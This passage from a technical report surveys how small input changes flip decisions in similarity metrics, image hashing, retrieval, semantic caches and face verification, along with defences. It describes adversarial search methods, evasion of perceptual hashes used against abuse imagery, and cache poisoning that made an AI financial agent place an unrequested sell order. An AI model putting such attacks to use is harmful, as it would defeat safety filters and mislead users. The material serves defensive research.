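The first limit restricts how much any single value can change, and the second restricts the overall size of the change. A change can satisfy either limit while breaking the other. Turning three pixels white breaks only the first, while changing every value by 4 levels gives a length of about 6, which breaks only the second. A model can therefore do well under one limit and badly under the other, so researchers need to report the type of limit as well as its size with any robustness figure.

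### How the search works

Earlier work had attacked only LPIPS. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) carried out the first systematic study of attacks across many image metrics. They used small image patches from the BAPPS dataset, keeping the 12,227 test triplets on which all five voters had chosen the same candidate. In each triplet, they altered the candidate that the metric rated closer to the reference, trying to make it rate as the more distant one.

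The search needs a single number to increase. If s is the distance from the reference to the attacked candidate and s_other is the distance to its rival, the number is

J = (s_other / (s_other + s) − 1)²

Suppose the distances start at s = 0.2 and s_other = 0.4. The fraction is 0.67 and J is 0.11. As the attacked candidate moves away from the reference, s and J both increase. When s reaches 0.4, the candidates tie and J is 0.25, and any further increase flips the choice.

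Ghildyal and Liu used projected gradient descent to raise J. At each step, the algorithm calculated the gradient of J and moved every colour value by a fixed amount, about an eighth of a level, in the direction that increased J. If a value had moved more than about 4 levels from its original value, the algorithm brought it back to that limit, which is the "projected" part of the name. It then measured the distances again and repeated until the choice flipped or 30 steps had passed.

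Repeating the gradient step matters because the harmful direction shifts as the image changes. When Ghildyal and Liu computed the gradient once and moved along it, they flipped 50% of the choices LPIPS had made correctly. With repeated steps under the same limit, they flipped 78%. Repetition made almost no difference for the two older formulas they compared, which contain no neural network.

### No metric withstands every kind of change

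Ghildyal and Liu also tried altering a single pixel by any amount, using an algorithm that tests many positions and colours, keeps the most harmful ones and recombines them. The table shows how often each search flipped a choice that had matched the human votes.

| Metric | Correct before the search | Flips, small changes everywhere | Flips, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 9,750 | 24% | 43% |
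| SSIM (compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows) | 9,883 | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR (neural network) | 10,191 | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS built on AlexNet | 11,303 | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS built on VGG | 10,976 | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS (compares overall structure and texture) | 11,158 | 21% | 67% |

DISTS was the most stable metric when small changes were spread across the whole image, but changing one pixel flipped two-thirds of its choices. SSIM was more vulnerable to widespread changes than to a single altered pixel, probably because it averages its results over many small windows. One altered pixel affects only the few windows that contain it, whereas widespread changes affect them all. It's less clear why a single pixel disturbs DISTS so much. LPIPS agreed with people most often before the search but did badly in both tests, so a metric that matches human judgments on ordinary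 images can still be unstable in the worst case.

The percentages for small changes are probably too low. The search took thirty steps of 0.001, so a pixel value could reach the limit of 0.03 (on Ghildyal and Liu's scale from −1 to 1) only if it moved in the same direction every time, and the changes often stayed below the limit. With larger steps, the share of judgments flipped rose from 78% to 88% for the AlexNet version of LPIPS and from 88% to 94% for the VGG version.

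The one-pixel percentages may be too high, because some of the changes could be visible. In one published example, the root-mean-square difference between the original and altered patches is 1.38 levels. If a single pixel in a 64 × 64 patch accounts for all of that difference, its colour values changed by about 88 levels. Ghildyal and Liu call the change hardly visible, but such a dot could stand out against a plain background.

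They judged visibility by eye and did not ask a panel of viewers. Using another similarity metric for this check would be risky, since a search can fool that metric too. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image-quality measures for its attacked images, partly for this reason and partly because the measures can disagree. Even nine measures can't replace asking people whether the two images look the same.

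Ghildyal and Liu also reversed the search, altering the less similar candidate to bring it closer to the reference. This flipped 60% of the correct choices made by the AlexNet version of LPIPS, compared with 78% in the usual direction. A worst-case search can therefore raise an image's similarity score as well as lower it, which matters for any system that treats a high score as a match.

### Why close calls flip first

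The margin of a forced choice is the gap between the two distances, which the search has to close to flip the judgment. Ghildyal and Liu measured the average gap separately for triplets where a metric agreed with the human votes and triplets where it did not. The flip rates here are for small changes across the whole image.

| Metric | Gap and flips where it agreed with people | Gap and flips where it disagreed |
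|---|---|---|
| LPIPS built on AlexNet | 0.169, 78% | 0.024, 99% |
| DISTS | 0.103, 21% | 0.022, 68% |
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 0.036, 24% | 0.025, 49% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 0.231, 100% | 0.064, 100% |

When LPIPS disagreed with people, its preferred candidate was usually only slightly ahead, so a much smaller change could flip the choice. Among the choices that flipped in the single-direction search, the average change needed was about 2.3 levels where LPIPS had agreed with people and 0.5 levels where it had not. Flips in the second group made LPIPS agree with people.

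A wide gap doesn't guarantee stability, though. WaDIQaM-FR had the widest average gap of the four metrics, yet nearly all its choices flipped. Scores on different metrics have different scales, and some respond faster to changes in the image. For small changes, a rough estimate takes both into account:

smallest change that flips the choice ≈ gap / rate at which the change closes the gap

In an invented example, a gap of 0.2 that shrinks by 0.1 per level closes after two levels, while a gap of 0.05 that shrinks by 0.01 per level closes after five. A tester can compare the gaps for different pairs only when the same metric scored them.

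The choice of triplets can matter as much as the choice of metric. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the search on two other datasets at 256 × 256 pixels. In one, they kept only triplets on which more than 85% of people preferred the same candidate, and 3.7% of DISTS's correct choices and 73% of LPIPS's flipped. In the other, which they didn't filter this way, 87% and 100% flipped. They suggest that the filtered triplets had wider gaps between the candidates. Their main results also come from triplets on which people agreed unanimously, so those flip rates would probably be higher on a set that included triplets people disagree about.

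### DreamSim, CLIP and DINO

DreamSim agrees closely with people on NIGHTS, so it is a good test of whether a newer, more accurate metric is also more robust to small changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered the reference image instead of a candidate, which affected its distance to both candidates at once. They used a stronger version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size as it runs, and repeated the search with several limits on the Euclidean size of the change. They also tested DreamSim's three component models separately. The table shows the percentage of choices that still matched the human votes.

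| Model | No change | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score near zero means that the search can almost always produce the wrong answer. At 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each colour value by only a third of a level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the image could erase part of this change. But a change of the same length could instead alter about 11% of the values by one full level, and at length 2 the average change is more than one level.

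Joining three models made DreamSim more accurate than any of them alone, but it was less stable than OpenCLIP or DINO for image changes of length 0.5. This may be because the search can target CLIP, the least stable of the three, and move its part of the joined embedding far enough to outweigh the other two. Ghazanfari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The components in that table had already been tuned on human choices from NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues also tested the original CLIP and DINO models, without tuning or any defence, under both limits described earlier (4/255 and a length of 3). Robust accuracy on NIGHTS was 0.0% to 0.1% for four CLIP models that had scored between 81.7% and 87.2% on unaltered images. For DINO, it fell from 90.2% to 1.1% under the first limit and 1.3% under the second. So the weakness doesn't come from tuning on human choices. Some training methods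 do make these models far more robust.

Croce and colleagues also repeated the test on DreamSim and its tuned components at length 3. Their results differ from those of Ghazanfari and colleagues by less than 0.2 points for all four models. Two teams rarely match this closely, and the agreement makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the near-zero scores.

A weak search can still make a model look stable. When Ghazanfari and colleagues used an older algorithm on DreamSim, accuracy was 52.9% with changes of length 1 and 52.7% with changes of length 2. The stronger search had reduced accuracy to 0.9% at length 2. Doubling the allowed length should normally flip many more judgments if plenty are still correct, so a score that barely moves suggests that the search has got stuck.

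Croce and colleagues ran three checks for missed flips on models trained to resist attack. They raised the limit on the size of the image change until accuracy reached zero, increased the number of search steps from 100 to 1,000, and added a search that doesn't use gradients. The extra steps lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and the search without gradients found no further flips. These checks matter most when a model appears robust, because a better search can hardly change the conclusion if robust accuracy is already near zero.

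Systems that look for copies of a picture have the same weakness, although they don't make a forced choice. Ghazanfari and colleagues took 500 photographs and searched for changes of length 1 that would move each photograph's DreamSim embedding as far as possible. An unaltered copy has a distance of 0 from its original. The altered photographs had an average distance of about 0.6 from theirs, as far apart as DreamSim places some photographs of entirely different things. A system that accepts only small distances would not recognise them as copies.

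*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) still treats the problem as open, describing neural image-quality metrics as highly vulnerable to such searches. It reports that training against attacks raised the rank correlation between scores and human quality ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84 under attacks not used in training. It also points out that an altered image may look slightly worse, so part of a drop in its quality score can be correct. Forced choices on which all human raters agree largely avoid this problem.

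### Searching without access to the model

A tester who has the model can use its gradients to look for a harmful change. An outsider can't calculate gradients for a model running on a company's server, which makes them less likely to find such a change and use it.

Hiding a model's parameters doesn't prevent an attack if outsiders can see its scores. The one-pixel search uses only scores, and it flipped 82% of the correct choices made by the AlexNet version of LPIPS. If outsiders can't see the scores either, they can run the search on a different model and hope that the altered images also fool the target model. Ghildyal and Liu call this a transferable attack.

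Ghildyal and Liu altered images to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested other metrics on the same images. The first search shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their colours, which bent the shapes in the picture by a tiny amount. It flipped 4,658 of the 11,303 correct choices. Ghildyal and Liu discarded the images with larger or visible changes, which left 2,726 triplets. In a second version, they also applied 20 steps of projected gradient descent to the shifted images. The last column of the table repeats the flip rates for a direct search on each metric.

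| Target metric | Flips, shifted pixels | Flips, shifted pixels and 20 steps | Flips, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| SSIM | 4% | 26% | 54% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3% | 11% | 100% |
| LPIPS built on VGG | 6% | 43% | 88% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% | 21% |
| PIM-1 | 31% | 39% | not tested |

Transferred changes were usually much less effective than a direct search. DISTS was the exception, but the comparison isn't direct because the images in the second version carried two kinds of change, and Ghildyal and Liu had selected triplets that were easy to flip for LPIPS and may have been easy to flip for DISTS too. The PIM-1 result is surprising because earlier tests had found it stable when an image moved slightly. However, those tests moved the whole image, whereas the search chose a harmful shift for each part of it.

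A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a metric is stable. WaDIQaM-FR had one of the lowest rates in the table, yet a direct search flipped nearly all its choices. The transferred images were made to fool LPIPS, and WaDIQaM-FR has different weak points. A company that tested its metric only with images made to fool another metric could easily conclude, wrongly, that its own was safe.

Transfer was even weaker on the filtered dataset, where people had clear preferences. Ghildyal and Liu tested 19 other metrics on 635 images of 256 × 256 pixels that had flipped LPIPS's judgment. The flip rate was below 5% for 15 of the metrics, and the highest was 11.4%, for the VGG version of LPIPS. An outsider with no access to a metric would therefore usually fail to flip its judgment on clear cases, though someone who can submit many images needs only a few of them to work.

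Many systems are only partly accessible because they add private components to a published model. For example, LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, filters out unsafe pictures with a small classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input. Croce and colleagues searched for changes of up to 8 levels using only the CLIP model, as if the classifier were secret. The share of unsafe pictures that the filter caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. When they included the classifier in the search, the share fell to zero.

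## Setting thresholds where decisions depend on similarity

Whether score drift flips a decision depends on how far the score is from the threshold. A company that buys a model usually can't change how much the scores drift, but it can choose the threshold, which affects how many pairs are close enough to flip and how serious the consequences of a flip are.

### Counting the pairs that can flip

Let s be a pair's score, τ the threshold and d the drift. The software declares a match before the change if s ≥ τ and after it if s + d ≥ τ. These two decisions can differ only if

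|s − τ| ≤ |d|

A pair can flip only if its score drifts towards the threshold by at least the distance between them. With a threshold of 0.90, a pair at 0.91 flips if its score falls by 0.02 but not if it rises by 0.02.

Suppose the shop compares 10,000 pairs of customer entries, 300 of them (3%) score within 0.02 of the threshold, and a typo never moves a score by more than 0.02. A typo can then change the decision on at most those 300 pairs.

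With one typo per pair, the actual number of flips would be well below 300. If the margins of those 300 pairs and the sizes of the drifts are both spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, about half of the drifts are large enough to reach the threshold. If scores rise as often as they fall, half of those drifts move the score away from the threshold, which leaves about 75 flips. The total rises towards 300 as customers and clerks make more typos.

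A test on a few thousand typos can't establish that drift never exceeds 0.02, so it's safer to estimate the percentage of drifts that do. If 1% are larger than 0.02, up to 97 of the 9,700 distant pairs might also flip, which raises the limit from 300 to 397. Neither figure covers deliberate attacks, because an attacker searching for the most damaging change can move a score much further than an accidental change does. An operator who expects attacks needs a second count that uses worst-case drift.

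The shop can work out these counts for any threshold from just the original scores and an estimate of drift, without running the model again.

### What moving the threshold costs

Moving the threshold changes the number of mistakes the system makes on unaltered entries, so the best place for it is not necessarily where the fewest scores lie nearby. The figures below are invented and again cover 10,000 pairs.

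| Threshold | Pairs within 0.02 | Same customer, kept apart | Different customers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 500 | 40 | 460 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 150 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 10 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, 0.90 is the best of these thresholds, with 220 mistakes. But wrongly merging two customers might send one person's bills to another, which could easily be ten times as bad as a duplicate account. Counting each wrong merge as ten duplicates gives totals of 4,640 at 0.85, 850 at 0.90 and 640 at 0.95, so 0.95 is then best, even though twice as many pairs can flip there as at 0.90. If a duplicate were ten times as bad as a wrong merge, 0.85 would be best.

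The extra flips at 0.95 are also less harmful than they look. Of the pairs that score between 0.90 and 0.95, 390 belong to the same customer and only 60 don't, so a flip in this range usually creates or removes a duplicate account, which is the less serious mistake in this case.

The shop could also have a clerk check the pairs around the threshold. The software could merge pairs at 0.91 or above, keep them apart below 0.89 and send the rest to the clerk. A drift of 0.02 could then move a pair into or out of the clerk's pile, but it couldn't turn an automatic merge into an automatic refusal. The clerk would check about 150 of the 10,000 pairs, if the 300 are evenly spread.

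### Search: a cut-off that moves with the query

A search engine compares a query with stored documents and typically shows the ten with the highest scores. Its cut-off is therefore the tenth document's score, which changes with every query. The flip rule still applies, but as in a forced choice, the margin is the gap between two scores, and the drift is the change in that gap. A typo that lowers one document's score by 0.02 and raises another's by 0.02 can close a gap of 0.04.

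When the right document drops off the first page, the user sees ten other results and may never know that a better one exists. Similarly, when a fact-checking system fails to match an edited claim, the user may never know that a match exists.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much five kinds of change to a query harm search results. It tested two smaller embedding models, Contriever and BGE-M3, and six built on large language models. Three of the six are general-purpose (Qwen3, Linq and GTE), and the other three specialise in queries that require reasoning. The table shows approximate losses on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, as a percentage of each model's original result.

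| Change | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling in one word | "party" becomes "paryt" | 42% for Contriever, 17% for BGE-M3, 6–12% for the general-purpose models |
| Synonym for one word | "come out" becomes "arriving out" | 22–27% |
| Paraphrase | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" becomes "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" | 13–20% |
| Common words removed | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" | 3–10% |

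The remaining change, swapping two words, had little effect on Contriever (about 3%) in a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, but it harmed several of the larger models more.

The general-purpose models are much more robust to typos than Contriever is, but training on top of a large language model doesn't guarantee that robustness. Two of the reasoning models, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, lost about 27% after a misspelling, more than the much smaller BGE-M3. No group of models handled synonyms well.

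Some of the losses from synonyms probably come from damaged queries. "When did the apple iphone se arriving out" is garbled, and worse results for it aren't clearly the search engine's fault. The paraphrase in the table has a similar problem, because it turns a character called King into a king. Li and colleagues generated these changes automatically, so a sample of human ratings would help separate bad rewordings from unstable models.

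Query length also affects how much paraphrasing hurts retrieval. Paraphrasing lowered retrieval performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, compared with 6.0 words on MS MARCO. One changed word is a sixth of a typical MS MARCO query, while a longer query has more unchanged words to make up for it. Operators whose users type two or three words can therefore expect larger losses than an average over many datasets suggests.

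These percentages are not flip rates. The underlying measure, nDCG@10, gives more credit the higher a relevant document appears in the first ten results. If a query has a single relevant document at rank r, the measure is

1 / log₂(r + 1)

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. A document below tenth place earns nothing. Suppose that every query originally had its document in first place. An average loss of 10% could mean that 10% of users no longer see the document at all, or that 27% of them see it in second place. The first outcome is far worse, and a tester needs top-10 overlap or a count of lost documents to tell them apart.

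Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust to these changes, but size gave no such advantage under Frank and Afli's heavier rewording. Size is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model unless the model is also tested on the changes that users actually make.

Crowding was a better warning sign. Models whose embeddings of different documents had a high average cosine similarity tended to be less stable under typos and other surface changes. Based on the flip rule, one possible reason is that crowded scores leave small gaps between competing documents, but this would only matter if drift didn't shrink along with the gaps. Training a model to spread out its embeddings did not consistently improve stability, so crowding may be a symptom of instability rather than its cause.

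Search also has to withstand documents planted to appear in other people's results. In tests where the attacker had full access to the model, planting 50 documents among millions put at least one of them in the top 20 results for 95% of Wikipedia questions with Contriever, 5% with Qwen3 and none with GTE. Documents made for one model mostly failed against the others. GTE was also the most stable model overall when queries changed, but a rate of exactly zero can mean that the attack's search for effective documents got stuck, as can happen with images.

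### Reusing stored answers

Chatbots receive many questions that differ only in wording. A semantic cache saves money by storing each question with its answer, comparing new questions with the stored ones, and returning a stored answer if the cosine similarity is high enough. Amazon and Microsoft offer this kind of cache.

If a typo pushes a score below the threshold, the language model answers a question it has already answered, and the company pays a little more. The more serious mistake is when a question that needs a different answer scores above the threshold, because the user then receives a wrong answer that no model has checked. This favors a high threshold, but a very high one leaves the cache with little to reuse.

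Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, argue that no threshold can solve the problem. They call a match valid if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. Suppose the cache holds an answer to "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?", and two new questions arrive (the scores are invented):

| New question | Score | Stored answer valid? |
|---|---|---|
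| "What's the daily paracetamol limit for a grown-up?" | 0.91 | yes |
| "How much paracetamol can a child take in a day?" | 0.95 | no |

Any threshold low enough to accept the valid match also accepts the dangerous one, and a threshold of 0.93 accepts only the dangerous one. Embedding models produce such cases for the same reason that they give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score.

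The overlap can be severe in real traffic. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three collections of prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. On 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, 84.2% of the matches were invalid. The share was 85.8% for a set of search queries and 46.7% for classification tasks. These figures come from one embedding model, e5, and the same threshold can be stricter or more lenient with another model. Still, an operator can't assume 0.90 is safe just because it sounds high.

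There is also a simple limit on how often a cache can return stored answers without making mistakes. Let h be the share of questions that find a match and v the share for which the stored answer would be right. The valid matches can't outnumber the questions that have a right answer in the cache, so

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − v / h

If only 20% of questions have a right answer in the cache but 50% find a match, at least 60% of the matches are wrong. An operator who lowers the threshold to save more money can therefore raise the match rate h past the point where some matches must be wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* as part of a broader argument about security. Ordinary cryptographic systems prevent forged matches by making the output change completely when the input changes slightly. A semantic cache can't do this because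 it works only if similar questions match.

An attacker can exploit this by planting a harmful answer in a shared cache under a question that matches other people's questions. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, roughly 80% to 90% of the targeted questions matched the planted entry, including on services from Amazon and Microsoft. If an AI agent acts on what the cache returns, it may also take harmful actions. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news and it placed a sell order. Giving each user a separate cache prevents one user from planting answers for another, but each cache finds fewer matches and the company stores many near-identical entries.

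In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the answer as well as the question to keep the shared cache safe. When a question matches a stored one, a small language model writes the first 20 or so tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if the two begin similarly. They report that almost no planted answers got through, while the cache kept more than 90% of its useful matches.

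A later comparison by Zhang, Yao and colleagues was much less favourable. They tested several defences on about 2,400 planted entries of three types, with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid matches.

| Defence | Blocked, hardest type for that defence | Blocked, easiest type | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 95.5% | none |
| LaCache | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
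| Language model compares the questions | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| New defence | 82.0% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

The two results for LaCache are compatible. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that a harmful answer differs clearly and early from the right one. "The tallest mountain in the Alps is the Matterhorn" differs from the correct sentence only by a name, so it can pass. The answers Liang and colleagues planted included advertising, malicious instructions and misinformation, and an advertisement is probably easier to tell from the right answer than a sentence with one wrong name.

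The new defence embeds shortened versions of each stored question in advance. It rejects a match if a shortened version fits the new question better than the full stored question does and the deleted words seem to have influenced the stored answer. An independent comparison would be useful because the defence's inventors also designed one of the three types of planted entry.

Even this defence does little about ordinary mistakes. On the LMArena prompts, it rejected 30.6% of all matches, most of them invalid, but so many matches were invalid that about 78% of the remaining ones would still be invalid. An operator who needs correct answers has to check whether a stored answer fits the new question, or restrict the cache to a narrow set of questions whose answers rarely depend on details.

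### Matching known images

Online platforms look for copies of known illegal images, especially images of child sexual abuse, without keeping the pictures. They compare perceptual hashes, short strings of bits designed to stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The distance between two hashes is the share of bits that differ, and platforms flag an image if the distance between its hash and any hash in the database is at most a threshold T. Lowering T therefore makes matching stricter, as raising a similarity threshold would.

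Each bit of the hash comes from a threshold decision. Apple's NeuralHash, for example, turns a picture into an embedding of 128 numbers and checks which side of each of 96 fixed planes the embedding lies on. Each check gives one bit. A slight change to the picture flips only the bits whose planes lie close to the embedding, so a slightly altered copy normally keeps most of its hash.

If a known picture's distance from its stored hash rises above T, the platform misses it. If an unrelated picture's distance falls below T, the platform may report an innocent person or show a private photograph to a reviewer. Scale makes these false matches hard to avoid. If two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching, a database of a million hashes gives each new picture a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A service that handles a billion pictures a day would then wrongly flag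 about 1,000 of them daily.

Two studies found perceptual hashing fragile. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five common hashing algorithms, including PDQ, which Meta uses. They could make the system miss more than 99.9% of the images by altering them, while keeping the content recognisable. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, produced false matches in NeuralHash by altering harmless images, about 90% of which then matched a hash from a stand-in database of dog photographs. They also report that standard image edits, which need no knowledge of the model, can change its hashes.

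In contrast, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PDQ, NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA show "notable robustness". The studies disagree mostly because they allowed the attacker to do different things.

| | Jain and colleagues | Struppek and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
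| Attacker's access | hashes only, in the main test | the whole model | hashes only |
| Tries per image | as many as needed | up to 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Damage to the image | limit raised until the attack worked | no fixed limit, but a penalty for visible changes | fixed limit, roughly 25 of 255 colour levels |
| Definition of success | distance above the system's threshold | exact match with a chosen hash | at least 30% of the bits change |

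Madden and colleagues argue that earlier work ignored realistic limits. They chose a threshold of 30% because most pairs of different images are further apart than that, so an attack succeeds only if the system treats the altered picture as a different one. But an operator who wants few false alarms needs a lower threshold, which an attacker can evade with a smaller change in the hash, so their test is harder for the attacker than many real systems would be.

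The limit on tries is also debatable. It suits a platform that computes hashes on its own servers and can notice someone submitting the same picture thousands of times, but it fits less well when the software runs on the user's phone, as Apple proposed in 2021, because the owner can run it in private as often as they like. Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, so full access to the model was also realistic in that case. The 5,000-try limit also partly reflects slow software, which Madden and colleagues say restricted how many images and queries they could handle.

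Their results are less reassuring than their conclusion. Even with these limits, the most effective attack hid 92% of the images from PhotoDNA, 28% from NeuralHash and 1% from PDQ. The low figure for PDQ depends heavily on the number of tries, since an attack in an earlier study they cite reached 73% with similar damage to the images and up to eight million tries. The evidence for robustness is stronger for false matches. For all three algorithms, no attack without access to the model made an image resemble a chosen target closely enough to count as a match. The test used only 100 images, but the contrast with the 90% that Struppek and colleagues achieved suggests that keeping the model secret matters much more for preventing false matches than for preventing missed ones.

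Loosening the threshold can counter evasion, but it creates more false matches. Jain and colleagues estimate that a threshold loose enough to make their attack difficult would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service, which would have to decrypt them. Madden and colleagues instead propose flipping 10% of the hash bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each try. This cut the highest attack success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. It also puts an exact copy at a distance of about 0.1 from its original instead of zero, which leaves the operator less room for a threshold between copies and unrelated pictures.

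Perceptual hashing remains in wide use despite these results. Madden and colleagues report that more than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, including Cloudflare and Dropbox. In December 2022, Apple dropped its plan to scan photographs on phones. It has also updated NeuralHash since researchers extracted the first version, and because the details are confidential, the published figures may not apply to the current one. Perceptual hashing can find unaltered and lightly edited copies at scale, but the absence of a match is not evidence that a determined person has not altered a known image. Filters that look for new explicit images can't rely on a list of known hashes and need a different kind of protection.

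### Verifying faces

A phone or a border gate compares the embeddings of a new photograph and a stored one, and accepts the person if their cosine similarity reaches the threshold. If a small change to the new photograph flips a correct decision, the system rejects the right person or accepts a stranger.

Operators usually start with the share of strangers they are willing to accept, called the false-accept rate. To find the threshold that gives this rate, they score many pairs of photographs that show different people and sort the scores. For a false-accept rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of these pairs exceed. With 500 photographs of different people, there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, so about 1,250 should score above the threshold. Each photograph appears in 499 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual face can affect many scores.

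A threshold found this way is valid only for photographs prepared like the ones used to set it. Working systems find the face, rotate and scale it to a standard position, and crop away the rest. If a tester gives the model whole photographs instead, shared backgrounds and framing raise the similarity scores between pictures of strangers, and the old threshold accepts too many of these pairs as matches. Similarly, each LLM judge needs its own threshold because it has its own scale.

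Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found this mistake throughout privacy research that develops small changes to photographs to stop face-recognition systems from identifying the person. Of thirteen published methods, ten used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard recognition models. The earliest use that the researchers could date was in 2021, and none of the papers explained where the numbers came from. The last two columns of the table show thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated for a false-accept rate of 1%.

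| Model | Copied threshold | Strangers accepted, whole photographs | Correct threshold, aligned faces | Correct threshold, whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 2.3% | 0.179 | 0.202 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 3.7% | 0.271 | 0.311 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.4% | 0.467 | 0.483 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 5.4% | 0.288 | 0.402 |

On aligned faces, the copied thresholds accept 0.8% to 2.0% of strangers, reasonably close to the intended 1%, but most of the papers tested whole photographs or rough crops. The collection behind the table doesn't identify the people in it, so a few pairs might show the same person twice. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with one photograph per named person. The copied thresholds accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of strangers on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned faces, which confirms the pattern.

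Because the copied thresholds are too low, the published results make methods look worse at dodging and better at impersonation than they are. A method succeeds at dodging if the altered photograph no longer matches the person pictured, and at impersonation if it matches someone else. Suppose an altered photograph gets a similarity score of 0.35 from MobileFace. Under the copied threshold of 0.302, this counts as a match, so the method fails at dodging but succeeds at impersonation. Under the correct threshold of 0.402, it does not count as a match, and both results reverse.

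The effect is large enough to change conclusions. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the released software for two published impersonation methods and corrected the threshold, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. Their uncorrected rate for the second method was far below the 75.8% that the original paper reports, and they could not fully explain the gap, so the halving is better evidence than the absolute figures.

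Preparing photographs realistically also changes the scores. For one simple dodging method, Parlayıcı and colleagues compared tests on whole photographs with tests on aligned faces, using a correct threshold for each. They repeated the comparison with stronger and weaker changes to the photographs.

| Largest change to any colour value | Dodging success, whole photographs | Success lost on aligned faces | Average rise in similarity to the owner |
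|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 0.030 |
| 16 levels | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 0.037 |
| 32 levels | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 0.028 |

The last column barely changes, yet the loss of success is eight times as large in the middle row as in the top one. With changes of 8 levels, nearly all the photographs still clearly match their owners, and with 32 levels, nearly all fall well short of a match. Many scores lie near the threshold only between these two strengths, where a shift of about 0.03 can flip them. A researcher who reported only success rates could therefore conclude that alignment matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the strength of the change. Reporting the score drift alongside the flips avoids this, and the drift doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

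A false-accept rate of 1% is convenient for research but far too high for a bank. A bank that is willing to accept one stranger in a million can't find its threshold from 124,750 pairs of strangers, because it would expect none of them to score above it. It needs many more photographs, taken with the cameras its customers use. It also needs scores for pairs of photographs of the same person, because strangers' scores don't show how often poor light or new glasses will lock a customer out.

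## Making similarity judgments more stable

An operator who can't find a threshold with few scores near it has to reduce the drift. The easiest ways are to change the model's input or combine several of its outputs. Changing the model takes more work, since it usually means embedding every stored item again and finding a new threshold.

### Cleaning the input

The shop could put addresses into a standard form before passing them to the model, so that "Ln" becomes "Lane" in every entry. The model then receives the same text for both spellings, so this difference causes no drift. Converting text to lower case removes differences in capitalisation, and Magomere and colleagues suggest it for models whose tokenisers distinguish case.

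Rules like these fix only the variations someone thought of, and they can erase real differences. Lowercasing turns "US" into "us", and a spelling corrector might change a customer's correct name from Morly to Morley.

A language model can clean up text that no list of rules covers. Magomere and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search. With the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, the retrieval score for claims with typos rose from 68 to 78, about the same as the score for those claims without typos (77). But every query needs a call to a large model, which adds cost and delay. GPT-4o also refused to rewrite two claims on sensitive political or religious subjects. Rewriting can also drop a detail or a "not", so the tester should run edits that change a claim's meaning through the whole system, including the rewriting step.

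### Averaging and reranking

Another option is to make several versions of an input, score each one and average the scores. If the drifts are independent and as likely to be up as down, averaging n versions divides their typical size by √n, so 16 versions reduce a typical drift of 0.02 to 0.005. With cosine similarity, the system can store one vector instead of 16, because the average score equals the dot product of the other item's unit-length embedding with the average of the 16 unit-length embeddings.

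Averaging can't remove an error that all the versions share. If a clerk has typed "Morly" by mistake, every version made by changing the entry's punctuation or word order still contains "Morly".

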